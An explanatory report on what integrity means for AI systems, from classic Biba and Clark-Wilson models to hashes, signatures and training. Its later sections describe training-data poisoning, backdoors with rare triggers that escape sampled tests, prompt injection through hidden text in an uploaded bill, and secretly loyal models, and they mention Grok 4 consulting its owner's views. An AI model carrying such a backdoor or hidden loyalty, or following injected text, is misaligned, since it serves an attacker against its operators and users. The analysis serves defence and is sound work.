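# Integrity of AI systems: what it means and how it is checked from training to use

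## What does integrity mean in computer security?

Integrity is one of the three properties that computer security aims to protect, alongside confidentiality and availability. If a stranger reads a patient's prescription record, the hospital has lost confidentiality. If someone changes the dose from 5 milligrams to 50, the record has lost its integrity, even if no outsider ever sees it. If ransomware locks the prescription database and the ward can't open it, the hospital has lost availability.

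The term "integrity" comes from computer security, where researchers argued in the 1980s over whether it means "unaltered" or "correct" and did not settle the question. Engineers and regulators now also apply it to AI systems, including the files that hold a trained model, the data behind the model, and the behaviour of the finished service. The distinction matters more for AI than for ordinary files, where the two meanings often coincide. A model file can be unaltered and still contain behaviour that somebody corrupted before the file was created.

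### NIST's definitions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes computer-security standards for the federal government, keeps a public glossary. The first definition under NIST's *data integrity* is the property that "data has not been altered in an unauthorized manner", and it covers data in storage, during processing and in transit. This is a claim about the data's history. If a nurse with the right to edit the record types 50 by mistake, the data still has integrity in this sense, because an authorised person made the change. (A variant in the same entry also counts accidental change and loss.)

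NIST says a system has *system integrity* when it "performs its intended function in an unimpaired manner", free from unauthorised manipulation, "whether intentional or accidental". An administrator who mistypes a setting can therefore destroy system integrity without any attacker being involved. The definition does not specify who decides what the intended function is, which matters more when a system's developer, operator and user want different things from it.

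### Biba: keep low-trust data away from high-trust objects

MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), an early formal treatment by Kenneth Biba, came out of a US Air Force project to build a secure computer that many users could share. Biba started from the dictionary sense of integrity, in which a person of integrity behaves consistently with some standard, whether or not the standard is good. Similarly, he wrote, a subsystem has integrity if it "can be trusted to adhere to a well-defined code of behavior". Someone outside the system must first establish that a program behaves properly, and Biba's rules then stop others from corrupting it.

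Corruption can be direct, as when an attacker overwrites a program's file, or indirect, as when the attacker supplies bad data or a bad subroutine that the program then uses. Biba compared the direct kind to a stabbing and the indirect kind to poisoning someone's food. File permissions guard against direct corruption, but to guard against indirect corruption, the system has to track where information came from.

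Biba therefore gave every subject (roughly, a running program) and every object (a file or other data store) an integrity level. A higher level means more confidence that the program will run correctly or that the data is accurate. Integrity levels are separate from secrecy levels because data that anyone may read can still need protection from changes. Biba's example is a database of interstate transport routes, which everyone may read but hardly anyone should be able to change, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency.

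The version that people now call "the Biba model" is the strict integrity policy. University of Illinois' *Integrity Policies* (2009), a set of lecture slides, gives its rules for a subject *s* and an object *o*:

- *s* may read *o* only if *i(s) ≤ i(o)*;
- *s* may write to *o* only if *i(o) ≤ i(s)*;
- *s* may start another subject only if that subject's level is no higher than its own.

Suppose a payroll program and the salary ledger both have integrity level 3, and a spreadsheet that arrived by e-mail has level 1. The payroll program may write to the ledger but may not read the spreadsheet. A level-1 program may read the spreadsheet but may not write to the ledger. If a program *s* reads object *a* and writes object *b*, the rules require *i(b) ≤ i(s) ≤ i(a)*, so *b* is never more trusted than *a*. The same inequality holds at every step of a chain, so information cannot reach a higher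 level even by passing through several programs.

The drawback is that the payroll program can't read the spreadsheet even when it contains a genuine change of address. Biba also described a gentler rule, the low-water-mark policy, under which a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of anything less trusted it reads: *i′(s) = min(i(s), i(o))*. The payroll program may then open the spreadsheet, but it drops to level 1 and can no longer write to the ledger. MITRE's report describes this as awkward in practice, since a program's level can't rise again unless the program is reinitialised.

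More seriously, the policies address only threats from outside a subsystem, as Biba acknowledged. A program that was already malicious or incorrect when someone gave it a high integrity level keeps that level. Biba left this problem to program verification.

### Clark and Wilson: change data only in approved ways

A bank can't keep untrusted data out, because every deposit slip is untrusted at first. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper arguing that security research had served the military's interest in secrecy at the expense of what businesses need. They were worried about fraud and error by authorised users. Purdue's *Integrity* lecture summarises their position as a rule that no user, authorised or not, should be able to change data in a way that causes the company's assets or accounts to be lost or corrupted.

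Clark and Wilson started from what a valid state of the data looks like. Young, in *The Clark-Wilson Model*, gives the standard example: the funds a bank holds at the start of the day, plus deposits, minus withdrawals, should equal the funds at the end. With *YB* for yesterday's balance, *D* for deposits, *W* for withdrawals and *TB* for today's balance:

*TB = YB + D − W*

A bank starts the day with $10,000, receives $2,500 in deposits (*D*) and pays out $1,200, so today's balance (*TB*) should be $11,300. A customer then deposits $300. The program that handles deposits has to raise *D* to $2,800 and *TB* to $11,600 in one step that either completes or doesn't happen at all. Clark and Wilson called this a well-formed transaction, meaning one that takes the books from one valid state to another. If a clerk could open the file and add $1,000 to *TB* alone, *TB* would be $12,600, but the opening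 balance plus deposits minus withdrawals would still be $11,600, and the evening check would catch the mismatch.

A cleverer clerk runs the deposit program and enters $1,000 that nobody paid in. Now *D* is $3,800, *TB* is $12,600, and the equation holds, but the vault contains $1,000 less than the books show. No arithmetic inside the computer can detect this, so Clark and Wilson added separation of duty. One person records deposits and another counts the cash, so the fraud needs two people. A log records who ran each program.

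In the Clark-Wilson model, constrained data items are the data being protected, such as account balances, and unconstrained data items are everything else, such as what a clerk types. Transformation procedures are the approved programs that may change constrained data. Integrity verification procedures check that the constrained data is in a valid state. The model has nine rules governing these elements. People must judge whether the system meets the certification (C) rules, and the computer applies the enforcement (E) rules.

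| Rule | Requirement | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures confirm that all constrained data is valid when they run | The evening check of *TB = YB + D − W* |
| C2 | Each transformation procedure turns valid data into valid data | An examiner confirms that "deposit" raises *D* and *TB* equally |
| C3 | The assignment of people to procedures separates duties | Whoever records deposits doesn't count the cash |
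| C4 | Each procedure writes enough to an append-only log to reconstruct what it did | The log shows clerk, time, account and amount |
| C5 | A procedure that takes unconstrained input turns it into valid data or rejects it | "Deposit" rejects letters and negative sums |
| E1 | Only certified procedures touch constrained data | Nobody edits a balance in a text editor |
| E2 | The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data | Clerk A may run "deposit" on branch accounts only |
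| E3 | The system authenticates every user who runs a procedure | Clerk A logs in first |
| E4 | Only the certifier may change these permissions, and may not run what they certify | The examiner can't make deposits |

C5 is the rule that differs most from Biba. According to the University of Illinois slides, a trusted party certifies the method that upgrades untrusted data and does not have to certify each piece of data. This works well for a sum of money, because a short program can check every possible input, but it is much harder when the input is free text. Both models are still taught, and UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) lists them together in one outline.

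### "Unaltered" or "correct"?

The 1987 paper drew enough attention that 38 specialists met that October at Bentley College in Massachusetts to test its model. They concluded that the model was a useful first approximation but was neither fully consistent nor complete (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989, *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*). One working group considered how a system relates to the reality it represents, and noted that an application can be in balance even when an error has occurred. The group suggested borrowing a method from auditors, who send confirmation slips to the other party in a transaction. This method relies on a check outside the computer, and it is hard to see how a check inside it could solve the problem.

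In January 1989, NIST hosted a second workshop, with 66 participants, which tried to define integrity. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (Ruthberg and Polk, 1989) shows that their definitions differed widely. An old federal glossary had defined data integrity as data being the same as in the source documents. Kurt Meiser held a similar view, that data has integrity if the system presents what it earlier received. Marvin Schaefer took integrity to mean that data is correct. Clark and Wilson, in a new paper, required data to be internally consistent and to match the real world well. Robert Courtney's discussion draft went furthest, defining integrity as meeting "an a priori expectation of quality" that is adequate for the circumstances.

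The working group on operating systems objected that Courtney's definition also covers the other two security properties. People expect a system to keep secrets and stay available, so a leak or an outage would count as a loss of integrity. The group proposed calling Courtney's idea "acceptability" and keeping "integrity" for properties such as control over changes, attribution of changes to a person or process, and proof of origin. This seems right, though a definition that covers only control over changes would not rule out the false deposit.

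Another group gave up on defining "integrity" and agreed instead that a thing *X* has some property *P* if *X* satisfies a specification *Y* with probability *Z*. It left *P* unnamed so that the meeting could move on. The formula is still useful, because anyone who fills it in has to state what they are checking, against what, and how sure they are. The telecommunications group added that a system keeps its integrity when change occurs if and only if the change is appropriate. On that view, a record that should have changed and didn't is also a failure.

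The workshop ended without a definition, and Ruthberg and Polk advised that each paper on the subject should say which definition it uses. The advice still holds, because NIST's glossary page *integrity* now lists more than twenty definitions. Most are about unauthorised change, but one, for satellite navigation and timing services, defines integrity as a measure of trust in the correctness of the information, and includes timely warnings when users should not rely on it.

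### What hashes and signatures prove

For "unaltered", at least, there are excellent tools. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fixed-length string, which works as a fingerprint. With SHA-256, the most common choice, the string is 256 bits long. The same input always gives the same output, and a tiny change scrambles it: the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given one. (Older functions such as MD5 and SHA-1 are no longer safe for this purpose, because researchers have produced pairs of different files with equal hashes.)

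A matching hash therefore proves, for all practical purposes, that the file is identical to the one used to compute the reference value, but it doesn't show who made the file. If an attacker replaces both the download and the hash printed next to it on the web page, the check still passes.

Digital signatures solve that problem. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, the signer's software computes its hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches this exact content and that only the private key could have produced it. They must still trust that the public key belongs to the named signer and that nobody has stolen the private key. A valid signature also doesn't show that the file is the latest version, since an old file with its old signature still verifies.

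Both tools detect tampering but do not prevent it, which is why a cryptographic definition in NIST's list refers to change that is unauthorised and undetected. Neither tool checks whether the content is accurate, so if the bank signs its ledger every evening, the ledger with the false $1,000 also gets a valid signature.

### From training data to a running model

A machine-learning model is a file of numbers called weights, together with software that uses them. Today's large language models have billions of weights. Such a model receives text in small pieces called tokens, converts them to numbers, and combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The output is a probability for each possible next token.

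Training sets the model's weights. In pre-training, the developer's software has the model predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, the software changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A weight *w* becomes *w − ηg*, where *g* is the rate at which the error grows as *w* grows, and *η* is a small step size. Post-training also adjusts these weights, but with much smaller and more selective material, such as example answers or ratings of the model's own answers. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them.

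Developers test the model on samples of input and infer how it will behave on the rest. They have to infer this because no programmer writes the model's behaviour down, and nobody can read it from the weights file. There is also no equation, like the bank's, that every correct answer must satisfy.

Inference is the use of a trained model to produce outputs, normally with its weights fixed. The serving software picks one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The operator usually places a system prompt before the user's text, with standing instructions such as to answer only questions about the company's insurance policies. A new system prompt can change a service's behaviour considerably without changing the hash of the weights.

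Conversely, quantisation gives a model file an entirely different hash, although the aim is for the model to behave almost as before. It rounds each weight so that it can be stored with fewer bits, which lets the model run on cheaper hardware. Seven billion weights take 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

In this report, an artefact is any stored file or record that can be hashed and signed, such as a dataset, a weights file or a system prompt. A service's configuration is everything that shapes its behaviour: weights, system prompt, the documents it retrieves, the tools it can call, filters, sampling settings, and the software and hardware it runs on.

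The life of such a system starts when a developer collects and cleans data. The developer then pre-trains, post-trains and tests the model, and decides whether to release it. After that, the developer packages the model, perhaps quantises it, and either distributes the file (the stage where model signing applies) or runs it as a service. An operator adds a system prompt and tools and makes the system available to users. Updates and monitoring continue for as long as the service runs. At retirement, the operator moves users to a successor and decides which weights and logs to keep, since an investigator may later need to reconstruct what the old system did.

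## What does integrity mean for a machine-learning system?

Suppose an insurer's assistant tells a customer that the deductible on a home policy is $250, when it is actually $500. If an ordinary program had made this mistake, an engineer could trace it to a line of code or a row in a database and use a log to find out who last changed it. But no line of code contains the assistant's answer. The error may come from the training data, an old document that the assistant retrieved, something in the customer's message, or chance in the choice of tokens. Whether the system has lost its integrity depends on which of these caused the error and on what "integrity" means.

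### Learned behaviour

A model's behaviour comes from training, not from written instructions. This makes models harder to defend, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting the most advanced models from tampering. A security tool can flag a line that an intruder has added to a program. If the intruder instead adds false examples to the training data, the examples affect weights that training would have changed anyway and leave no obvious trace.

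A machine-learning system also rarely has a full specification that defines correct behavior. An engineer can require a deposit program to reject negative sums, and then point to the code that does so. The insurer can write some requirements for its assistant, such as quoting the deductible in the customer's own policy and never promising that a claim will succeed. Nobody has written down the rest, such as what makes an explanation of flood cover clear enough.

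Safety engineers found the same gap in their standards. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) noted that existing assurance standards, such as DO-178C for aircraft software, ISO 26262 for cars and EN 50128 for railways, did not cover activities such as collecting data, labelling it and training a model. It concluded that existing certification objectives were insufficient for systems that contain machine learning.

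A hash can confirm which weights file the insurer is running, but not what the file does. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of NIST slides (Vassilev, 2025), shows the weights of a very small network at successive steps. One weight goes from 0.6095 to 0.6381, then 0.6562, then 0.6516. Nobody could tell from these numbers what the network is for, and Vassilev calls weights "meaningless to scan". The slides still recommend scanning downloaded models. Some model file formats can also carry code that runs when software opens the file, and a scanner can look for that code. Researchers do analyse weights for signs of backdoors, so "meaningless" may be too strong, but they can't find the $250 answer by reading the file.

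A changed hash does not show how much a model's behaviour has changed, because flipping even one bit of one weight produces a completely different hash. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. If a fault flips the last bit of the fraction, a weight of 0.5 becomes about 0.504, and the model will almost certainly answer as before. If it flips the top bit of the exponent, the same weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which will probably turn the output into nonsense.

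Language models also differ from conventional software in how they handle inputs. An accounting program treats a customer's name as data, whatever the name is. A language model receives the system prompt, the customer's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, and any part of that sequence can steer the output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the problem to SQL injection, an attack in which text from a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally dependable fix, so a sentence in a repair bill that a customer uploads may act as an instruction.

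### Where Clark-Wilson breaks

Much of the bank's model carries over to model development. The weights are constrained data, the documents in the training set are unconstrained data, and training is the transformation procedure that turns the documents into weights. Rule C5 seems harder to apply. In the wording that Katzke and Ruthberg reprint, it requires someone to certify that the procedure performs only valid transformations, or none, "for any possible value" of the untrusted input.

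Nobody can certify that a sound training program will produce an accurate model, because the model also depends on the training data. If a developer runs the program on thousands of documents that wrongly put a deductible at $250, the model will give $250 as the answer, even though the program has no bug and processed the documents correctly.

Computer scientists can't prove that a training program always produces a valid set of weights, because "a valid set of weights" has no exact definition. A large number of possible inputs doesn't by itself rule out a proof. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible documents of only 100 tokens, but there are infinitely many lists of numbers, and computer scientists can prove that a sorting program puts every one of them in order because "in order" is exactly defined. The developer could add a filter that rejects harmful documents,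 as the deposit program rejects letters. But certifying the filter would raise the same problem, because someone would need an exact rule for telling which documents will make a future model misbehave, alone or in combination.

Rule C1, the bank's evening check, has no exact counterpart either, so developers test samples. If the insurer tests its assistant on 1,000 questions drawn at random from those customers ask, the assistant might answer all of them correctly. With an error rate of *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. The insurer can therefore be fairly confident that the assistant gets fewer than 3 in 1,000 ordinary questions wrong. But if the phrase that triggers a backdoor occurs in one question in a million, the test has only about a 0.1% chance of including it. An attacker can also pick a phrase that no customer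 would use, so that a sample of customers' questions would not include it at all.

Biba's integrity levels are also hard to apply to machine learning. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) notes that developers often collect training data from several sources with different integrity guarantees. Biba's strict policy would bar a high-integrity training program from reading public web pages. The low-water-mark policy would let the program read them, but would lower it and its weights to the level of the least trusted page. Every model trained on the open web would then have the lowest integrity level.

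Much of Clark-Wilson still applies to machine learning. A developer can limit who may start a training run, have one person prepare the data and another approve it, and log every step. But the log is less useful than the bank's, which an auditor can search to find the clerk who entered the false deposit. *A Marauder's Map* describes recording a compromise as particularly difficult for machine learning, because researchers poorly understand how training relates to later performance and have few formal tools to analyse it. As a partial remedy, it mentions identifying the training examples behind a particular prediction.

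*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023) proposes the more modest target of certifying the training data, the training process and the resulting model separately. Its example integrity checks are whether the dataset is protected from alteration, whether the process includes adversarial training (practice on deliberately misleading inputs), and whether the packaged model is tamper-proof. These checks are useful, but the first and last establish integrity only in the sense of being unaltered.

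### Three definitions

Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as an attack in which someone deliberately interferes with an AI system to "force it to misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that serves the attacker's objective. If the system makes predictions, the attacker can poison its training data or use evasion, which means altering an input so that the model makes a wrong prediction. A few marks on a stop sign, for example, can make a car's software classify it as a speed-limit sign. For a system that generates text, prompt injection can also be an integrity violation.

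The taxonomy classifies some related problems separately from integrity violations. Poisoning can count as an attack on availability if the attacker aims to deny other people reliable service. Getting a chatbot to produce forbidden material is a misuse violation, a category for attacks on the owner's restrictions. The taxonomy excludes flaws in design or implementation that cause failures, such as inaccuracy, without an adversary. Vassilev's slides call these inherent risks and refer readers to other standards.

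NIST's taxonomy covers attacks, so accidents fall outside its scope. This omission does not mean that NIST considers accidental failures compatible with integrity, since the agency's glossary includes accidental manipulation under system integrity.

Banerjee and Aarne say that an AI system has integrity if it is free from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. They apply this definition to the weights, the training data, and the infrastructure for training and inference. They consider attacks by foreign states, insiders, terrorist groups, and AI systems that tamper with the training of their successors. Some attackers want to make the model worse (sabotage), and others want to make it work for them (subversion).

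Because the definition uses "or", a change violates integrity if it is either unauthorized or hidden. An engineer who changes the training data without permission violates it, even if the whole team knows. So does a chief executive who orders a hidden change through the proper channels. A definition based only on authority would not cover the second case, because the executive is the one who grants authority. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives because they can often override security controls, can justify unusual access as a business need, and may influence internal reviews.

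However, the definition doesn't specify who a modification must not be kept secret from. Developers routinely keep their post-training data confidential, so customers don't know about most of the changes a developer makes. The clause about compromising the model's behaviour is presumably meant to exclude ordinary trade secrets, but the definition provides no standard for deciding what counts as compromising.

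In *The Age of Integrity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) distinguishes a narrow sense of integrity from a broad one. In the narrow sense, integrity means that nobody has tampered with data in transit or storage. In the broad sense, which he adopts, data must be correct and accurate from collection to deletion, and inadvertent mistakes count as violations. His examples of integrity measures include the undo button and the reboot, which are useful even without an attacker. He also counts stickers on road signs and prompt injection as integrity violations, as does the NIST taxonomy.

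Schneier supports the broad sense with an analogy to privacy. A website that leaves personal data exposed has had a privacy breach even if nobody looked at the data. Similarly, he argues, a system that fails to guarantee the accuracy of its data has had an integrity breach even if nobody manipulated the data. Taken literally, this standard is very demanding, because a system whose data happened to be accurate would still be in breach if nothing guaranteed that accuracy. No developer can guarantee the accuracy of a language model's answers, so every language model fails the standard if it extends to answers.

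*AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2025) divides integrity into input, processing, storage and contextual integrity. Contextual integrity concerns whether information flows in ways that people expect. The paper's example is a smart speaker that listens to family conversations and uses them to build advertising profiles, which most people would call a violation of privacy.

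### Accurate, predictable and uncorrupted

Some of the disagreement comes from running together three properties. An accurate system gives right answers. If a system is predictable, someone who knows it can say in advance how it will respond. A system is uncorrupted if nobody has manipulated it without authority and no fault has damaged it. The insurer's assistant could have any one of these without the other two:

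- **Accurate only.** An attacker has planted a backdoor. The assistant answers 97 of 100 ordinary questions correctly, but which three it gets wrong changes from day to day, and nobody at the insurer could foresee what it does when the trigger appears.
- **Predictable only.** An intruder has changed the system prompt so that the assistant always gives the deductible as $250. It is wrong every time, in the same way.
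- **Uncorrupted only.** The insurer has chosen a model that is too small for the job. Nobody has tampered with it, but it gives $250 on Monday, $400 on Tuesday and $1,000 on Wednesday.

Each property also needs its own kind of test. The insurer can check accuracy by comparing answers with the policy documents, and check one part of predictability by asking the same question many times. Neither test would find the backdoor in the first example. To show that a system is uncorrupted, the insurer needs evidence about its history, such as who supplied the data and who could change the prompt. Even a complete history might not reveal that the data was already poisoned.

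### Six cases

The table applies the three definitions to hypothetical events at the insurer. "Yes" means the system has lost integrity under that definition. The last column shows whether comparing hashes would reveal a difference between the files in use and the files the insurer approved.

| Case | Vassilev and colleagues | Banerjee and Aarne | Schneier, broad sense | Would a hash check find it? |
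|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Poisoned data, valid signature.** An outsider plants false documents online. The developer trains on them and signs the weights. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Random bit flip.** A disk fault changes one stored weight, and the answers turn into nonsense. | No, since nobody interfered on purpose | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| **Worse update.** The developer openly releases a new version, the insurer approves it, and it makes more mistakes. | No | No | Yes, as an inadvertent mistake | No |
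| **Misleading input.** Hidden text in a repair bill makes the assistant recommend payment. | Yes | No, since nobody modified the system | Yes | No |
| **Changed world.** The deductible rises to $750, and the assistant still quotes $500. | No | No | Yes, since the data is no longer accurate | No |
| **Approved but hidden loyalty.** The developer's chief executive approves training that steers customers to a repair firm he owns. | Depends on who sets the intended objectives | Yes, since it is secret | Probably | No |

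The three definitions agree only on the poisoned data. The hash check detects only the bit flip, the one case that wasn't caused by anyone's action or decision.

The bit flip and the poisoned documents are the less certain entries. Nobody authorised the bit flip, so on a literal reading Banerjee and Aarne's definition covers it. But they also describe integrity as freedom from tampering, and every attacker they discuss has a goal, so they may have meant only deliberate changes. The definition is also awkward to apply to the poisoned documents, since anyone may publish a false claim about insurance on their own website. But they clearly regard poisoning as the main threat, so "unauthorized" must refer to the effect on the model, not the act of publishing.

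Whether the hidden loyalty violates integrity under the NIST wording depends on whose intentions count. If the chief executive decides what the system is for, it performs as intended and there is no violation. If the insurer or its customers decide, he has interfered with the system for his own benefit. Schneier's broad definition covers the case if the assistant makes false claims about the repair firm. It is less clear that the definition applies if the assistant only mentions that firm first and others last, because each statement may be accurate.

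### Is the broad definition too broad?

The objection to Schneier's definition is that it makes integrity a synonym for quality. People expect a good system to be accurate, current, fair and easy to understand, and if every shortfall is a loss of integrity, the word no longer distinguishes one kind of failure from another. A developer who puts a poisoned dataset and a model's weak arithmetic in the same incident queue is likely to handle one of them badly, because the poisoning requires preserving evidence, finding out how the attacker got in and warning other customers, while the weak arithmetic requires a better model or a calculator.

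Recent proposals use "integrity" to cover a wide range of properties. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) distinguishes epistemic, control, temporal, organisational and ecosystem integrity. Organisational integrity concerns whether institutions can still audit and override their systems, and ecosystem integrity concerns the health of the wider information environment. *AI Integrity* (2026), a governance paper with the same main title as Banerjee and Aarne's report, defines integrity as a transparent and auditable path from evidence to conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is correct. These are all reasonable goals, but an engineer who had to check all of them would be checking almost everything.

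The dispute over what integrity means began before the term was applied to machine learning. Sandhu's *On Five Definitions of Data Integrity* arranged five definitions from the most general to the most restrictive. Expected quality, which Courtney championed at the NIST workshops, was at the general end. Sandhu had proposed a narrower definition with Sushil Jajodia, under which integrity covers safeguards against improper modification, but Sandhu and Jajodia (1990) conceded that there can be no universal answer to what "improper" means. So a narrow definition still requires saying what a particular system is supposed to do.

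Defenders of the broad definition reply that a narrow one misses most failures that happen. Schneier and Ottenheimer list ten examples of integrity failures, and about six of them had no attacker. Those without one include the Ariane 5 rocket, which self-destructed after a number overflowed, the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost because two programs used different units, and the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024.

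The reply may well be true, but these examples are weak evidence for "most". They were chosen to illustrate a point, and only five of the ten involve AI systems. Two of those five had no attacker: a ChatGPT bug that showed users other people's conversations, and biased pictures from the image generator Midjourney. The ChatGPT bug was at least as much a loss of confidentiality as of integrity.

I think a better argument for including accidents, however common they are, is that an operator usually notices the symptom before the cause. If the share of correct answers falls from 96% to 85% overnight, the insurer doesn't yet know whether somebody tampered with the prompt, a disk failed or the developer changed the model. (A hosted model can change while its name stays the same.) If the definition covered only attacks, the insurer couldn't tell whether this was a loss of integrity until it had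 finished investigating. It makes more sense to treat the fall as a loss of integrity immediately and record the cause when it is found.

### A working definition

The definition from here on keeps the two halves of the NIST glossary apart and ties both to a written specification. An AI system has integrity if it has both of these:

- **Data integrity:** nobody has altered any artefact in its configuration without authority, and no fault has damaged one, since an authorised person approved it.
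- **System integrity:** the running configuration performs the function in the specification, unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation, whether deliberate or accidental.

Someone must write the specification before the check, and it must include the level of error that the operator accepts. This draws on Courtney's idea, quoted in Katzke and Ruthberg's report, that data has integrity "when it is no worse than we think it is". One of the report's position papers gives the example of a stock list, which never matches the warehouse exactly but is good enough if the differences don't affect the decisions people make with it. Similarly, an assistant that is right 95% of the time is mediocre, but it keeps its integrity if the insurer approved it on that basis.

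Second, the specification must state whose interests the system serves, and operators, auditors and users must be able to read that part. The developer may keep its training data and security filters confidential. But nobody at the company, however senior, has the authority to approve a loyalty that the people relying on the system don't know about. This condition is a choice about who should have a say, and it doesn't follow from the glossary.

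Suppose that in all six cases the insurer's specification requires at least 95 of 100 answers to match the customer's policy on the day of the question, and forbids the assistant to favour any repair firm. The poisoned model has lost system integrity even if it still scores 97, because an outsider manipulated it. The bit flip always destroys data integrity, but system integrity probably survives if the flip only moves a weight from 0.5 to 0.504. An authorised update that lowers the score from 98 to 96 reduces quality without breaching the specification, but a drop to 93 is a loss of system integrity. The hidden text in the repair bill also causes a loss of system integrity, because whoever wrote the bill had no authority to instruct the assistant. When the deductible rises, the unchanged assistant loses system integrity once its score drops below 95, though it would not if the specification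 only required answers to match the policies as they stood in January. The chief executive's loyalty training violates the specification regardless of who approved it.

A single wrong answer within the accepted error rate, such as the $250 the customer heard, is not a loss of integrity unless someone finds that unauthorised manipulation or a fault caused it.

This definition is weak because it depends on what the insurer remembers to write down. If the specification sets one overall score and most customers write in English, the answers to Spanish-speaking customers could become much worse while that score stays above 95. A baseline, a record of how the approved configuration behaved, can help because the insurer can compare later answers with it even where the specification has a gap, though someone still has to judge whether a difference matters.

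## How can training corrupt a model?

Poisoning is inserting or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, the insurer's specification forbids its assistant to favour any repair firm, but a firm could try to get text recommending the firm into the training data. If it succeeds, the developer's own software will train the recommendation into the weights, without the firm having to break into the developer's servers.

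### How a poisoned example changes the weights

The training software handles a poisoned document like any other. At each position in the text, the model assigns some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the software computes a loss, *L = −ln p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. The model calculates these probabilities from a score for every possible token, and each training step pushes the score of the actual next token up with a strength of *1 − p*. To do this, the software works backwards through the network to compute *g*, the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight *w*, and changes the weight to *w − ηg*, where *η* is the learning rate.

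Suppose a planted page says that storm victims should call Hartwell Repairs, and the model gives "Hartwell" a probability of 0.001. The loss is 6.9 and the push is 0.999. On an honest page where the model gave the next word a probability of 0.9, the loss and the push are both 0.1. The push is about ten times as large for the planted word, and the formula does not depend on whether the page is true.

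Honest pages can still outweigh the poisoned ones. If thousands of them recommend other firms after a storm, the model becomes more likely to name those firms and less likely to name Hartwell. A backdoor is harder to counteract in this way. The poisoned documents pair the unwanted behaviour with a trigger, a phrase or circumstance that occurs almost nowhere else, and the model learns to behave that way only when the trigger is present. Clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

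This is also why overall accuracy can stay normal. If a share *f* of questions contains the trigger, and the model's accuracy is *a₀* without the trigger and *a₁* with it, its overall accuracy is *(1 − f)a₀ + f·a₁*. If *a₀* is 97%, *a₁* is zero and one question in a million contains the trigger, overall accuracy is 96.9999%, which an ordinary test could not distinguish from 97%.

### Sabotage and subversion

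Sabotage, as Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity* uses the term, can make a model less intelligent or increase the computing power it needs for the same work. Developers can usually detect this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

Subversion, which makes the model work for the attacker, is often harder to notice. Its mildest form is a systematic bias, such as a consistent slant towards one government's views. Because the slant appears whenever the subject comes up, evaluators can find it by asking about the subject repeatedly. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays dormant without its trigger. (The two categories overlap: a backdoor that makes a model write nonsense is sabotage, but benchmarks would miss it.)

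The form that worries researchers most is the secret loyalty. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, explains that some loyalties are active only when a password is given and others in every conversation, with a range in between. Loyalties also vary in how much freedom the model has, from one fixed action to whatever it judges would help the principal. A narrow loyalty might make the insurer's assistant name Hartwell Repairs whenever a claim mentions a certain postcode. A broad one might make it look for ways to help Hartwell in every conversation, such as praising the firm in one and discouraging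 a complaint about it in another.

The summary also requires that someone caused the loyalty on purpose, which the definition in the paper's abstract does not. This difference matters for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which was found in July 2025 to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was an unintended result of information the model had about who made it. If that is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty by the summary's definition, but users who didn't know about the behaviour were in much the same position as if it had.

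### What access does an attacker need?

An outsider can poison pre-training just by publishing text where a developer will collect it. But the attacker can't control whether the text survives filtering, whether the developer selects it, or what the model learns from it. Banerjee and Aarne compare this to "spray and pray".

Banerjee and Aarne conclude that poisoning post-training data generally takes an insider, because the data is mostly private. An insider can read the developer's filters and write examples that pass them. They also suspect that developers check this data less strictly than they check text from the web.

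Outsiders can also corrupt training in several ways. If the developer trains on user ratings, users can influence later training by giving a thumbs-up to bad answers. Developers often buy examples from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They also download datasets that strangers have posted. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes an attacker who uploads a public dataset of worked reasoning and hides the unwanted behaviour in the reasoning steps, while keeping the questions, core logic and final answers sound. Models trained on it did well on standard benchmarks, and a filter that checked only the answers would have found nothing wrong.

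An attacker with access to the weights could edit them directly, but Banerjee and Aarne consider this easier to detect. Developers save checkpoints during training and record the loss at each one, so crude damage shows up as a sudden jump in the loss. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about someone swapping the finished weights file for another, which signatures can guard against.

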